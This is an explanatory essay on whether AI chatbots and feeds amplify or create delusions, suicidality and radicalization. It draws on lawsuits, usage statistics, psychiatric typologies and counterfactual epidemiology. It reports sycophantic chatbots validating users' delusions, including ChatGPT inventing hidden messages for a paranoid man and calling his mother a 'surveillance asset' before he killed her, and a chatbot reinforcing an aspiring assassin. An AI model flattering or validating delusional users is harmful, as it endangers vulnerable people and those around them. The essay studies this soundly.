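# Telling whether AI systems amplify existing dispositions or create new ones

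## What the question is and why it matters

Some people have become delusional or suicidal during weeks of heavy conversation with an AI chatbot. Others have come to believe in a conspiracy, or to support political violence, while watching videos that software picked for them. The software may have worsened a tendency the person already had or created a new one. It may also have had no part in the change, if the person was getting worse for other reasons and happened to be using it at the time.

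In public, the question mostly comes up in disputes between families and companies. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that sues technology firms, announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with the chatbot. His family's lawyers say he was healthy, with no history of mental health issues, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reported on seven earlier, similar suits. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, who was 48 when he sued, had used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years. He says it then drew him into delusions, though he had no earlier mental illness.

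OpenAI points to users' lives outside the chat. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) mentions "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" in discussing the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The company's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) adds that such cases have many factors that the first court filings often leave out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some "may be in very fragile mental states".

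These are the statements of parties to a lawsuit, and press coverage adds only limited evidence. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles on 36 cases. Of the 61 articles they could code for evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. Chat logs seldom show how the user was doing the year before.

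The harms at issue are delusions, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, conspiracy belief and radicalization (a move towards extreme views or support for violence). For each of them there are three possibilities:

1. *Selection.* People who are already unwell, or already lean towards a belief, seek the system out. Illness and use go together, though neither the chatbot nor the feed has caused anything.
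2. *Amplification.* The system makes an existing disposition stronger, longer or more harmful.
3. *Creation.* The system produces a belief, symptom or tendency in someone who did not have it.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then worsens the illness. That would be selection followed by amplification, so proving selection would not prove that a company's product did no harm.

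### The ideas the question rests on

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality and their thinking, beliefs and perception change. A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Mania, which can occur with psychosis, brings grandiose ideas, high energy and little need for sleep. The press uses "AI psychosis" for cases that involve chatbots, but Olisaeloka and colleagues stress that this is not a formal diagnosis, and that the accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. A person can therefore fit the label without having an illness such as schizophrenia.

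Most explanations of how a chatbot might contribute start from sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. Researchers trace this partly to training, because developers adjust the models towards replies that human raters prefer, and people like agreement. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London described the result as "a sort of echo chamber for one".

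Sycophancy suggests amplification, since a sycophantic chatbot agrees with views the user has already expressed. But chatbots also add details of their own. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT endorsed the idea and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The man already suspected that there were hidden messages, and ChatGPT supplied their content. Whether this counts as amplifying a paranoid disposition or creating several new beliefs depends on what one chooses to measure.

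A recommender system chooses the next post or video in a feed from what other people have made, whereas a chatbot writes something new for each user. Both adapt to the person, which makes their effects hard to separate from the person's own inclinations.

Claiming that an AI system caused a harm, whether by amplifying a disposition or creating one, means claiming that the same person would have fared better without the exposure, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead compare users with other people, but these comparisons can be confounded by a third factor that drives both the use and the harm. For example, people who have stopped sleeping have more time to chat at night and a higher risk of psychosis, so heavy users would have higher rates of psychosis even if the chats had no effect. Randomly assigning the exposure addresses this problem because, in a large enough trial, the two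 groups will have about the same number of bad sleepers and be similar in other ways, known or unknown. No ethics board would let researchers assign people to a treatment they expect to cause delusions, so experiments have to study milder outcomes.

### What a count of distressed users can show

The best-known figures on the subject come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

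These numbers are large, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. If 560,000 of these users would have been in the same state that week without ChatGPT, its net effect is zero. If only 460,000 would have been, ChatGPT accounts for 100,000 people in distress, and if 600,000 would have been, it has kept 40,000 well. OpenAI's count would be the same in all three cases. The count also rises as ChatGPT gains users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and at an unchanged 0.07% that makes 630,000 people, or 70,000 more, without any change in anyone's risk. OpenAI correctly notes that mental health symptoms are "universally present in human societies", but measuring ChatGPT's effect requires the rate among comparable people who do not use it.

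The count itself is also uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease. If a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are healthy. OpenAI acknowledges that with conditions this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported figures. The count could also be too low, because a user may hold a delusion and never type anything that looks like one.

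### What hangs on the answer

First, the answer affects whom to protect. If chatbots only amplify existing dispositions, the people at risk are those who have one, and clinicians can look for them, ask about their chatbot use and agree on precautions. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) propose "digital advance statements", which would build a patient's relapse prevention plan into the chatbot's behaviour. If chatbots also create delusions in people without any history, clinicians can't identify everyone at risk in advance, so protection has to be built into the product for every user.

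The total harm also depends on whether chatbots amplify existing dispositions or create new ones. In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot, and 20,000 of them have a marked vulnerability to psychosis. If the chatbot causes a crisis that would not otherwise have happened in 1 in 100 of these vulnerable users, it harms 200 people. If it does the same to 1 in 2,000 of the other 980,000 users, it harms 490, even though their individual risk is one-twentieth as high. Safeguards for vulnerable users would reach none of those 490. Creating new dispositions could therefore cause more total harm than amplifying existing ones, even if clinicians notice only the amplification.

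The question also matters for deciding who is responsible for harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered the social media version of it in a case that a young woman named Kaley had brought against YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the companies made an argument from selection: they blamed her family history and difficulties at home and school, and said she had turned to the platforms to cope. Kaley made a claim of creation. She testified that she had not had the negative feelings behind her body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's looks, before she used social media and its beauty filters. Her claim is nearly impossible to check because, by her account, she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9.

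The jury found both companies liable and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta; both said they would appeal. According to CPR News' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), the plaintiff's side had to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether social media had amplified an existing disposition or created a new one. A prior condition does not defeat such a claim, and in some suits it is part of the claim. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared his delusions with ChatGPT and alleges that it deepened them. A verdict in such cases can settle liability without answering the scientific question.

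### An older form of the dispute

Social scientists had much the same argument about radio and newspapers. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential election and published the results as *The People's Choice*. One chapter, *The Reinforcement Effect*, covers voters whom the campaign confirmed in a choice they had already made. The chapters on either side cover activation, where the campaign brought out a leaning the voter had not yet acted on, and conversion, where a voter changed sides. In this field's terms, reinforcement is close to amplification and conversion is close to creation.

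Joseph Klapper reviewed the wider literature in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). According to Papacharissi's summary in *Uses and Gratifications*, he concluded that media effects were minor and depended on many psychological and social factors, but he did not dismiss indirect or slow effects. Klapper (1963) restated the main finding that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" and tends to reinforce what its audience already believes. He also complained about the public's yes-or-no questions to researchers, such as whether the media debase tastes. "Does ChatGPT cause psychosis?" is the same kind of question. Klapper thought that by accepting such questions as posed, he and his colleagues had tied themselves to models with one cause and one effect, and had kept using those models after they knew better.

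The old finding that campaigns only reinforce existing views may not fully apply to chatbots. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, count the Erie County study among the field's pioneering works but report the criticism that its results are specific to one place and one year. Every listener in 1940 also heard the same radio speech, while a chatbot's replies draw on the user's own words and history. And reinforcement was a reassuring result for elections, because confirming a voter's party loyalty does no harm. But a man whose suspicion of his mother is reinforced until he is certain may become dangerous to her and to himself.

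### Where opinion stands

Sceptics regard AI psychosis as an old problem in a new medium. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that people with psychosis have always worked the technology of their day into their delusions, and that chatbots probably don't justify a new diagnosis. It does acknowledge one critical difference, which is that chatbots converse, unlike books and films.

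Morrin and colleagues took a middle position in a 2026 article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, which collects 20 cases from the news media. According to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, three themes recur in these cases: spiritual awakening, a sentient AI, and romantic attachment to the chatbot. In the passages that BGR quotes, Morrin's group judge that chatbots might "validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. The group leave open whether chatbots can bring on psychosis in someone without such vulnerability. The evidence on this is lopsided because a reporter can confirm an earlier diagnosis, but even a psychiatrist with the full records would hesitate to certify that a person had no vulnerability.

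In the abstract of *Delusions by design?*, Morrin and colleagues read the current evidence as pointing to reinforcement of delusions "rather than induction of de novo schizophrenia". Schizophrenia is narrower than delusion, so this leaves room for new delusions in people who never develop schizophrenia. Morrin has also argued, in Pharmaceutical Technology's *AI psychosis*, that if chatbots caused psychosis out of nowhere, the rise in cases would be massive. This argument counts against a strong, common effect but not against a rare one. If chatbots created psychosis in one in 100,000 users each year, 800 million users would yield 8,000 cases, spread across the world's hospitals.

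Augustin and colleagues keep both possibilities open and suspect that they involve different processes. Using other researchers' typology, they call a chatbot an "amplifier" when it worsens existing psychiatric symptoms and a "catalyst" when new symptoms emerge in a previously healthy person. They think catalyst cases are better compared to people drifting into conspiracy belief or a cult. They also state plainly that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

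In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the first count of amplifier and catalyst cases in a large American hospital system. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They classed 18 as amplifier cases and 3 as catalyst cases; in most of the others, AI had become the object of the delusion. These counts support amplification less strongly than they appear to, because 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. Since 17 and 18 add up to 35, at least seven patients must belong to both groups, which means the raters judged that a chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in people who had never been treated for psychosis. Whether those patients had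 a disposition before they used the chatbot, or only by the time a doctor saw them, depends on when one takes the baseline and what one counts as a symptom.

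## Defining amplification and creation so that they can be measured

Some definitions of AI psychosis do not distinguish amplification from creation. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) criticises a definition by Yeung and colleagues that covers the "onset or exacerbation" of psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. This definition includes both a previously healthy person who develops a delusion and a patient with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse but has not lost touch with reality.

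### What a chatbot can contribute to an illness

The table describes a hypothetical man who uses a chatbot every day. Each row compares what happens to him in one year with what would have happened if he had never used it.

| Role of the chatbot | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Delusion from June to August | The same |
| Content only | Delusion from June to August, about the radio | Same months, equally severe, but about the chatbot |
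| Acceleration | Delusion starts in October | Delusion starts in June |
| Worsening | Delusion from June to August; he keeps his job | Same months, but he stops working and threatens a neighbour |
| Prolonging | Delusion from June to August | Delusion from June to December |
| Creation | No delusion; no sign of a tendency in January | Delusion from June to August |

Worsening and prolonging are both forms of amplification. The table leaves out another form, in which a mild tendency develops into a first episode. Suppose the man was mildly suspicious in January and would have stayed that way, but the chatbot made him delusional in June. Although his delusion is new, the chatbot built on a tendency that a good questionnaire could have detected in January. A first episode is therefore not enough to show creation.

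A chatbot in the content-only role can be mistaken for a cause, because the patient may talk about nothing else. Nielsen and Osler rely here on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience, such as a memory or a hallucination, and its content, meaning what the experience is about. The content of delusions changes with the times. James Tilly Matthews, whose case was published in 1810 and is one of the oldest records of schizophrenia, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Looms supplied content for his delusion, but nobody thinks they caused his illness.

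The content of a delusion can still affect how much harm it does. The man with the Chinese food receipt switched off a printer he shared with his mother, and she got angry. According to press reports that Augustin and colleagues cite, ChatGPT suggested that her reaction fitted someone "protecting a surveillance asset". He later killed her and himself. If he would have been just as paranoid without ChatGPT, but about strangers he would never meet, then ChatGPT changed only the content of his delusion but made it far more dangerous. Its role would then count as "content only" if the outcome being measured is a diagnosis, but as "worsening" if the outcome is violence.

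### Where the catalyst and amplifier labels leave cases unclear

The labels "catalyst" and "amplifier" come from a typology that Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Torous explains its four roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). A chatbot is a *catalyst* if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. It is an *amplifier* if it worsens the symptoms of someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. It is a *coauthor* if it encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time. Torous's example is the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had reinforced his statement that he was an assassin. A chatbot is the *object* if the delusion is about the chatbot itself, such as a belief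 that it is sentient.

"Catalyst" corresponds to creation, and "amplifier" to worsening and prolonging. "Object" often corresponds to content only, as in Torous's example of a person who is developing schizophrenia, comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, and would probably develop the illness even if they lost access to the chatbot. The typology has no label for acceleration. "Coauthor" has no counterpart in the table because it describes what passed between user and chatbot and leaves open what the user would have done otherwise. For example, the Windsor intruder's chat log doesn't show whether he would have carried out his plan without the chatbot or only fantasized about it.

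One patient can also fit two labels. In Torous's example of an amplifier, a patient who has been managing an illness well stays up all night in a "fake romance" with a chatbot, sleeps less and withdraws from other people. If the patient also believes the chatbot is conscious and loves him, the chatbot is both an amplifier and the object of a delusion.

The border between catalyst and amplifier is the least clear part of the typology, because it depends on how the terms are worded. For example, a woman might suspect for two months that her colleagues are plotting against her, tell no doctor, then start using a chatbot and become delusional. By the definitions Torous gives in an interview, the chatbot is a catalyst, since she has no documented history. Augustin and colleagues apply "amplifier" to any worsening of pre-existing psychiatric symptoms, so by their definition it is an amplifier.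 It would also be an amplifier under the summary of the typology in Lehrer's blog post *What is 'AI Psychosis'?*, which includes "prodromal" symptoms, the early signs that precede a first episode. Later in the interview, Torous describes the catalyst role differently, as applying to a person who "was not likely to develop the illness". If her suspicions were the beginning of schizophrenia, she would not be a catalyst case by that description.

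These definitions variously rely on medical records, symptoms, or a forecast. Torous says that catalyst cases are very rare, but how rare they are depends partly on the definition. A definition based on medical records will yield more catalyst cases than one based on symptoms, because many people with early symptoms have never seen a psychiatrist.

### Outcomes with and without the exposure

Epidemiologists have a way of defining effects that does not start by sorting patients into types. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, sets it out. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the exposure, and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have had over the same period without it. The effect of the exposure on that person is

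Y(1) − Y(0).

Let Y be 1 if the person becomes delusional during the year and 0 if not. The effect is then 1 if the chatbot causes a delusion that would not otherwise have occurred that year, 0 if it makes no difference to whether one occurs, and −1 if it prevents one.

The size of the effect depends on how one defines the outcome, Y. The man whose delusion lasted until December instead of August would have been delusional that year either way, so the effect on a yes-or-no outcome is 1 − 1 = 0. If Y counts months of delusion, the effect is 7 − 3 = 4. For acceleration, the effect depends on when the study ends. If the man falls ill in June instead of October, a study that ends in September finds an effect of 1, and a study that ends in December finds 0. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, count a factor as a cause if at least one person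 would not have fallen ill at that moment without it, even if something else would have made the person ill later. They warn that the usual comparison at the end of a study misses such cases (contributory but not excess cases) and can make a true cause look harmless.

Y(0) needs a definition as well. Höfler points out that comparing a drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from comparing it with an older drug. Similarly, "without the chatbot" could mean no chatbot at all, a less sycophantic one, or whatever else the person would have done with those hours. If a lonely man would have spent his nights on a conspiracy forum, Y(0) may be nearly as bad as Y(1). The chatbot's effect also includes harm that doesn't come from anything it tells him, such as harm from keeping him awake.

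In practice, researchers estimate this effect as an average over groups. Amplification means that the exposure makes the outcome worse, on average, among people who had the disposition at baseline, and creation means that it does so among people who did not. If the average effect differs between the two groups, epidemiologists call this effect modification. Both averages can be above zero, so a chatbot can amplify and create at the same time, and it is useful to estimate how large the effect is at each level of disposition. Höfler adds that the modifier, here the disposition, must precede the outcome and must not be affected by the exposure. A questionnaire that a patient fills in after three months of heavy chatbot use therefore cannot measure baseline disposition, because the chatbot may have changed the answers.

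### Why the scale matters

In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1% are disposed to psychosis. Among the disposed users, 2% would have an episode in a year without the chatbot, and 3% would have one with it. Among the other 99%, the chatbot raises the yearly risk from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

| | Disposed | Not disposed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Cases without the chatbot | 200 | 99 |
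| Cases with the chatbot | 300 | 198 |
| Extra cases | 100 | 99 |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Risk difference, per 100,000 people | 1,000 | 10 |

A statement that a chatbot "mainly amplifies" has no definite meaning unless the scale is given. Measured by relative risk, the chatbot affects healthy people most, because it doubles their risk and raises the risk of disposed people by only half. Measured by added risk, its effect is 100 times as large for disposed people, because it adds 1,000 cases per 100,000 of them and only 10 per 100,000 of the others. Measured by total extra cases, it does almost as much harm by creation (99 cases) as by amplification (100 cases). All three descriptions are correct. Choosing a single scale doesn't remove the problem, because the two groups start from such different risks. If the chatbot multiplied everyone's risk by the same number, it would still add far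 more risk for disposed people than for the others. If it added the same amount to everyone's risk, the relative increase would be far larger for healthy people.

For decisions about protection, the risk difference is usually more useful. Keeping 100 disposed people away from this chatbot for a year prevents one episode on average, while preventing one among people without the disposition requires keeping 10,000 away. But the number of extra cases is a net figure. An increase of 100 could mean that the chatbot triggered episodes in 150 disposed people and prevented them in another 50.

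The split between 100 and 99 also depends on who counts as "disposed". Suppose that 60 of the 99 extra cases in the larger group occur among 40,000 people with mild, occasional suspicions. If researchers lower the cut-off to include these people, amplification accounts for 160 extra cases and creation for 39, although nothing has changed for any user.

Selection concerns who uses the chatbot, so it is not part of Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose that, with the same starting risks, the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 40% of disposed people use it and only 20% of the rest do. Users would then have about 49 episodes per 100,000 people a year and non-users about 25, so the risk would be about twice as high among users without any amplification or creation.

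### When a harm needs both the person and the chatbot

The shares of a breakdown due to the patient's vulnerability and to the chatbot need not add up to 100%. The sufficient-cause model from epidemiology shows why. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) describes the model using Kenneth Rothman's image of a pie. Each slice is a component cause, and a person falls ill when one pie is complete. A pie for a delusion might consist of a vulnerability, several weeks of bad sleep and a chatbot that agrees with everything. If any slice is missing, this pie does not cause the illness, but the same person might later complete another pie, perhaps with a bereavement in place of the chatbot.

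In this model, a cause is stronger in populations where the other causes it needs are more common. If a chatbot harms only people who are both vulnerable and sleepless, the same chatbot will look dangerous in a population with many such people and harmless in one with none.

Vineis and Kriebel also present Ottman's classification of the ways a gene and an environmental exposure can combine. In one pattern, people with porphyria variegata have severe skin problems, which barbiturates can worsen to the point of death, while people without the disorder don't have this reaction. This is pure amplification of an existing illness. In a second pattern, people with a certain enzyme deficiency usually have no symptoms but develop severe anaemia if they eat fava beans. This is also amplification in the sense used here, because the beans harm only people with a measurable disposition, yet these people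 would not have had the anaemia without the beans. So chatbots could harm only vulnerable people and still play a large part in the harm. In a third pattern, smoking and an inherited protein deficiency each raise the risk of chronic lung disease, and together they raise it much more. Vineis and Kriebel suspect that most interactions between genes and environment in common chronic diseases are of this kind.

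The worked example follows the third pattern. If the risks from disposition and the chatbot simply added up, a disposed user's yearly risk would be 2.01%, which is the 2% that disposed people have anyway plus the 0.01 percentage points that the chatbot adds for everyone else. The actual figure is 3%. Höfler explains that when the joint risk exceeds the sum in this way, the two factors must be acting together in at least some people. However, the risks can also add up exactly when some people need both factors. Only the risk difference has this logical link to joint causation. Someone who looked only at the risk ratios, 1.5 for disposed users and 2.0 for everyone else, might wrongly conclude that disposition protects people from the chatbot.

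Without the chatbot, there would have been 200 cases among disposed users instead of 300, so the chatbot was needed for 100 of the 300, or 33%. Without the disposition, these 10,000 people would have had the same risk as everyone else, assuming that the disposition is itself a cause and not just a marker of one. That comes to 2 cases, so the disposition was needed for 298, or 99%. The shares add up to about 133% because many cases needed both causes and count toward both shares. In the fava bean example, the shares add up to 200% because every case needed both the enzyme deficiency and the beans. These shares can total more than 100%, unlike the percentages jurors use to divide responsibility between defendants.

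### Vulnerability declared after the fact

One objection is that creation, defined this way, can never be found, because whenever a healthy person becomes psychotic, someone can say they must have been vulnerable all along. Torous points out that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia, and that lost sleep and isolation can push people with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. Nielsen and Osler think that a chatbot user must "in all likelihood" have certain predispositions to develop psychosis, and they note that even drug-induced psychosis seems to involve some predisposition.

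They may well be right, but under the sufficient-cause model their claim can't help to tell cases apart, because it is true of all of them. If one user in 10,000 becomes delusional, that user must have differed from the other 9,999 in some way, even if it was only a bad month. Every person who comes to harm was vulnerable in the sense of having the other causes that the harm required.

Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the disposition in advance. They choose a measure, a cut-off and a date before the exposure, and then test whether the chatbot raises the risk among people below the cut-off. This makes the claim of creation testable. If the 990,000 undisposed people in the example had 99 cases with the chatbot and 99 without it, that measure would show no sign of creation.

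A sceptic can answer that the extra cases came from people whose disposition the measure missed. Suppose that all 99 cases that would have occurred without the chatbot came from such people, and that the chatbot multiplied their risk by 1.5, as it did for the disposed people the measure found. There would then be about 149 cases with the chatbot, or 50 extra. The example has 99 extra, so about half of the apparent creation would remain unexplained. To explain all of it, the sceptic would have to suppose that the hidden group was more sensitive to chatbots than the known one. That is possible if, say, many of them were in the early stages of illness, but it is a further claim that a better baseline measure could test.

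A drawback of this reply is that "creation" now means creation relative to a particular measure. Nielsen and Osler suspect that the question Morrin's group left open, about people "with no history and without excessive risk factors", may stay open. It will stay open at least until someone specifies which risk factors are excessive.

### Slow changes in a person's sense of reality

Nielsen and Osler also argue that the debate over whether AI induces or amplifies delusional *beliefs* covers only part of what may happen. They draw on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. A person's sense of what is real normally depends on other people, who see the same world from their own position and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no position of its own, but its replies can feel like agreement from someone who does. Most users hear from many other people too,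 but for someone who is isolated or already unwell, the chatbot may gradually replace them, until a view of the world that nobody else shares feels ordinary.

They call this "existential drift", to distinguish it from what Morrin's group call "epistemic drift", in which a person loses confidence in shared knowledge. Existential drift need not involve delusion or amount to psychosis. Some users might feel a growing tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the one around them. Others might not notice anything, because the chatbot's affirmation hides the loneliness that would normally make them notice. Something similar happens in cults and conspiracy groups, though those involve other people. Nielsen and Osler describe parts of this account as speculative, and they offer no data and no way to score the drift.

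Even so, the objection exposes a real weakness in yes-or-no outcomes. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10 for how far a person has lost touch with shared reality, psychiatrists diagnose psychosis at 8 or above. One user starts the year at 2 and another at 6. Each would rise by 1 point without a chatbot but rises by 3 with one. The user who started at 6 ends at 9 instead of 7 and is diagnosed, while the user who started at 2 ends at 5 instead of 3 and is not. The chatbot had the same effect on both, but a study that counts diagnoses would find harm only in the user who started at 6 and would report pure amplification.

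The definition Y(1) − Y(0) can handle changes of degree, because Y can be a position on a scale that researchers measure every month. *Playing with the dials of belief* offers some clinical support for this approach, describing reported cases that range from drift too mild for a diagnosis to full delusions. But if users don't notice their own drift, questionnaires that ask them about it will miss some of it, so researchers would also need reports from family or friends.

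Slow change also makes the date of the baseline matter more. Consider a woman who has no unusual beliefs in January, becomes suspicious by March because of her conversations with a chatbot, and is delusional by June. A study that takes its baseline in March will find that the chatbot amplified an existing disposition, while one that takes it in January will find that the chatbot created a new one. Both findings are correct for the months they cover, but only the January baseline captures the chatbot's whole effect, because the chatbot had already contributed to her disposition by March.

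## Establishing what was there before the exposure

Few people fill in a psychiatric questionnaire before they start using a chatbot, so investigators usually have to reconstruct the baseline from medical records, old messages and relatives' memories. Where these sources have gaps, an old disposition looks new, and AI systems seem to create dispositions more often than they do.

Press reports have some of the largest gaps. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, lists cases from the news along with each person's mental health history. One woman came to believe that she was God and that ChatGPT was an AI version of herself. The study lists her history as "None reported", which could mean that a journalist asked her family and doctors and found nothing, or that nobody asked.

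People are much more likely to mention an earlier diagnosis if they are asked about one. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Only 9% of the 90 reports by relatives, partners and others did so, because their form had no question about earlier diagnoses. If the true rate in those reports was also 55%, 49 of the 90 people had a diagnosis rather than 8, and the overall share was 55% rather than the published 32%. The raters also thought the illness was the person's first in 59% of the second-hand reports, compared with 32% of the first-hand ones. The missing question could explain part of this gap, though relatives may also report different cases.

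### Medical records

A big advantage of medical records is that they are dated. Nothing that happened in 2025 can have influenced what a doctor wrote in 2023. But a record contains only what the patient told a clinician and the clinician wrote down.

Healthcare Innovation's *Study* reports that electronic records, when compared with insurance claims, lacked a diagnosis for about 27% of patients with depression and 28% of those with bipolar disorder. The records also lacked 89% of psychiatric hospital admissions and emergency visits, probably because many of these took place elsewhere. *Severe mental illness diagnosis in English general hospitals 2006-2017* looked at 13,786 people known to have schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a similar illness. General hospitals had recorded some psychiatric diagnosis for 77% of them, including 97% of those with more than ten admissions but only 57% of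 those with one. Records are therefore least reliable for people who rarely see a doctor, so these people are especially likely to appear to have no history.

What investigators find also depends on which part of the record they read. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review, cites a study in which diagnostic codes alone would have missed 110 of 119 mental health diagnoses, although the information was elsewhere in the record. The review also describes how clinicians treat a missing entry as a sign that nothing is wrong. If no note mentions that a patient skips medication, they may assume that the patient takes it.

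### A worked example of missed history

Suppose 100 people become delusional while using a chatbot. Before they first used it, 90 of them had symptoms and 10 had none. Their medical records show 70% of the earlier symptoms and contain no false reports of symptoms.

| | History in the records | No history in the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had earlier symptoms | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Had none | 0 | 10 | 10 |
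| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Of the 37 cases that look new in the records, only 10 are. The other 27 people were already ill, so the investigators would report nearly four times as many new cases as there were.

Investigators who know that the records capture 70% of histories can correct for the missing ones by dividing 63 by 0.7, which gives the true figure of 90. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. A rate of 80% gives 79 people with earlier symptoms and 21 new cases, while 65% gives 97 and 3. The detection rate for diagnosed illness in the studies above is close to 70%, but records probably capture a much smaller share of symptoms that never led to a diagnosis.

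### Symptom scales and belief ratings

A questionnaire can pick up what a patient never told a doctor or a doctor never coded. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* compared depression questionnaires with diagnostic codes in 644,387 cases. Only 44.5% of patients whose answers put them in the most severe category had a code for depression, so a study that relied on the codes would have counted more than half of them as not depressed.

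Conspiracy beliefs and extreme political views seldom appear in medical records, so researchers ask people to rate how likely a claim is to be true, for example from 0 to 100. These ratings cover only the claims researchers ask about. A man who rates every conspiracy on the survey at 5 may still be ready to believe that his mother is spying on him. People will also rate claims they have never thought about, and those who distrust researchers may hide what they think.

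Measuring people only once before the exposure also leaves the results open to regression to the mean. A score reflects both a person's usual state and the week they filled in the form, and people with extreme scores are more likely to have had an unusual week. On a suspicion scale with an average of 30 and a correlation of 0.7 between two measurements a few months apart, people who score 60 the first time will average about 51 the second time (30 + 0.7 × 30), and people who score 10 will average about 16 (30 − 0.7 × 20), even if nothing happens in between. If all of them had used a chatbot in the meantime, it would seem to have calmed the suspicious people and created a new suspicion in the trusting ones.

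The remedy is to compare users with non-users who had the same first score, since both groups will drift towards the average in the same way. Averaging two baseline measurements also helps. In this example, people whose average was 60 would fall by about 5 points instead of 9. Regression to the mean can also make a chatbot look helpful, because someone who turns to it in their worst week will probably feel better later whatever it tells them.

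### Earlier messages and the memory of relatives

Old messages, searches and posts are dated records in the person's own words, but a chatbot log starts only with the exposure. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. After they confiscated her phone, they found thousands of chatbot messages, the earliest from three months before. The log shows roughly when the exposure began, but finding out how she was before then would mean looking at her texts to friends or earlier searches.

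Such material is easy to misread. A search for "how to tell if someone is following you" could come from paranoia, a real stalker or a crime novel. A lack of odd searches also proves little, because people don't type everything they fear. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports on a study with Stanford University that will examine patients' chat logs. The researcher Karthik Sarma calls the question of whether illness or heavy chatbot use came first a "chicken and egg" problem. Chat logs can help establish the order of events after the first chat, but an illness that began earlier may have led to that chat.

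Relatives can describe how someone slept, worked and behaved for years before the exposure. But they don't see everything, as the girl's parents discovered, and what happened later affects what they remember. If a boy spent his evenings alone, his mother may remember the first signs of withdrawal if he becomes delusional at 20, but a studious child if he becomes an engineer.

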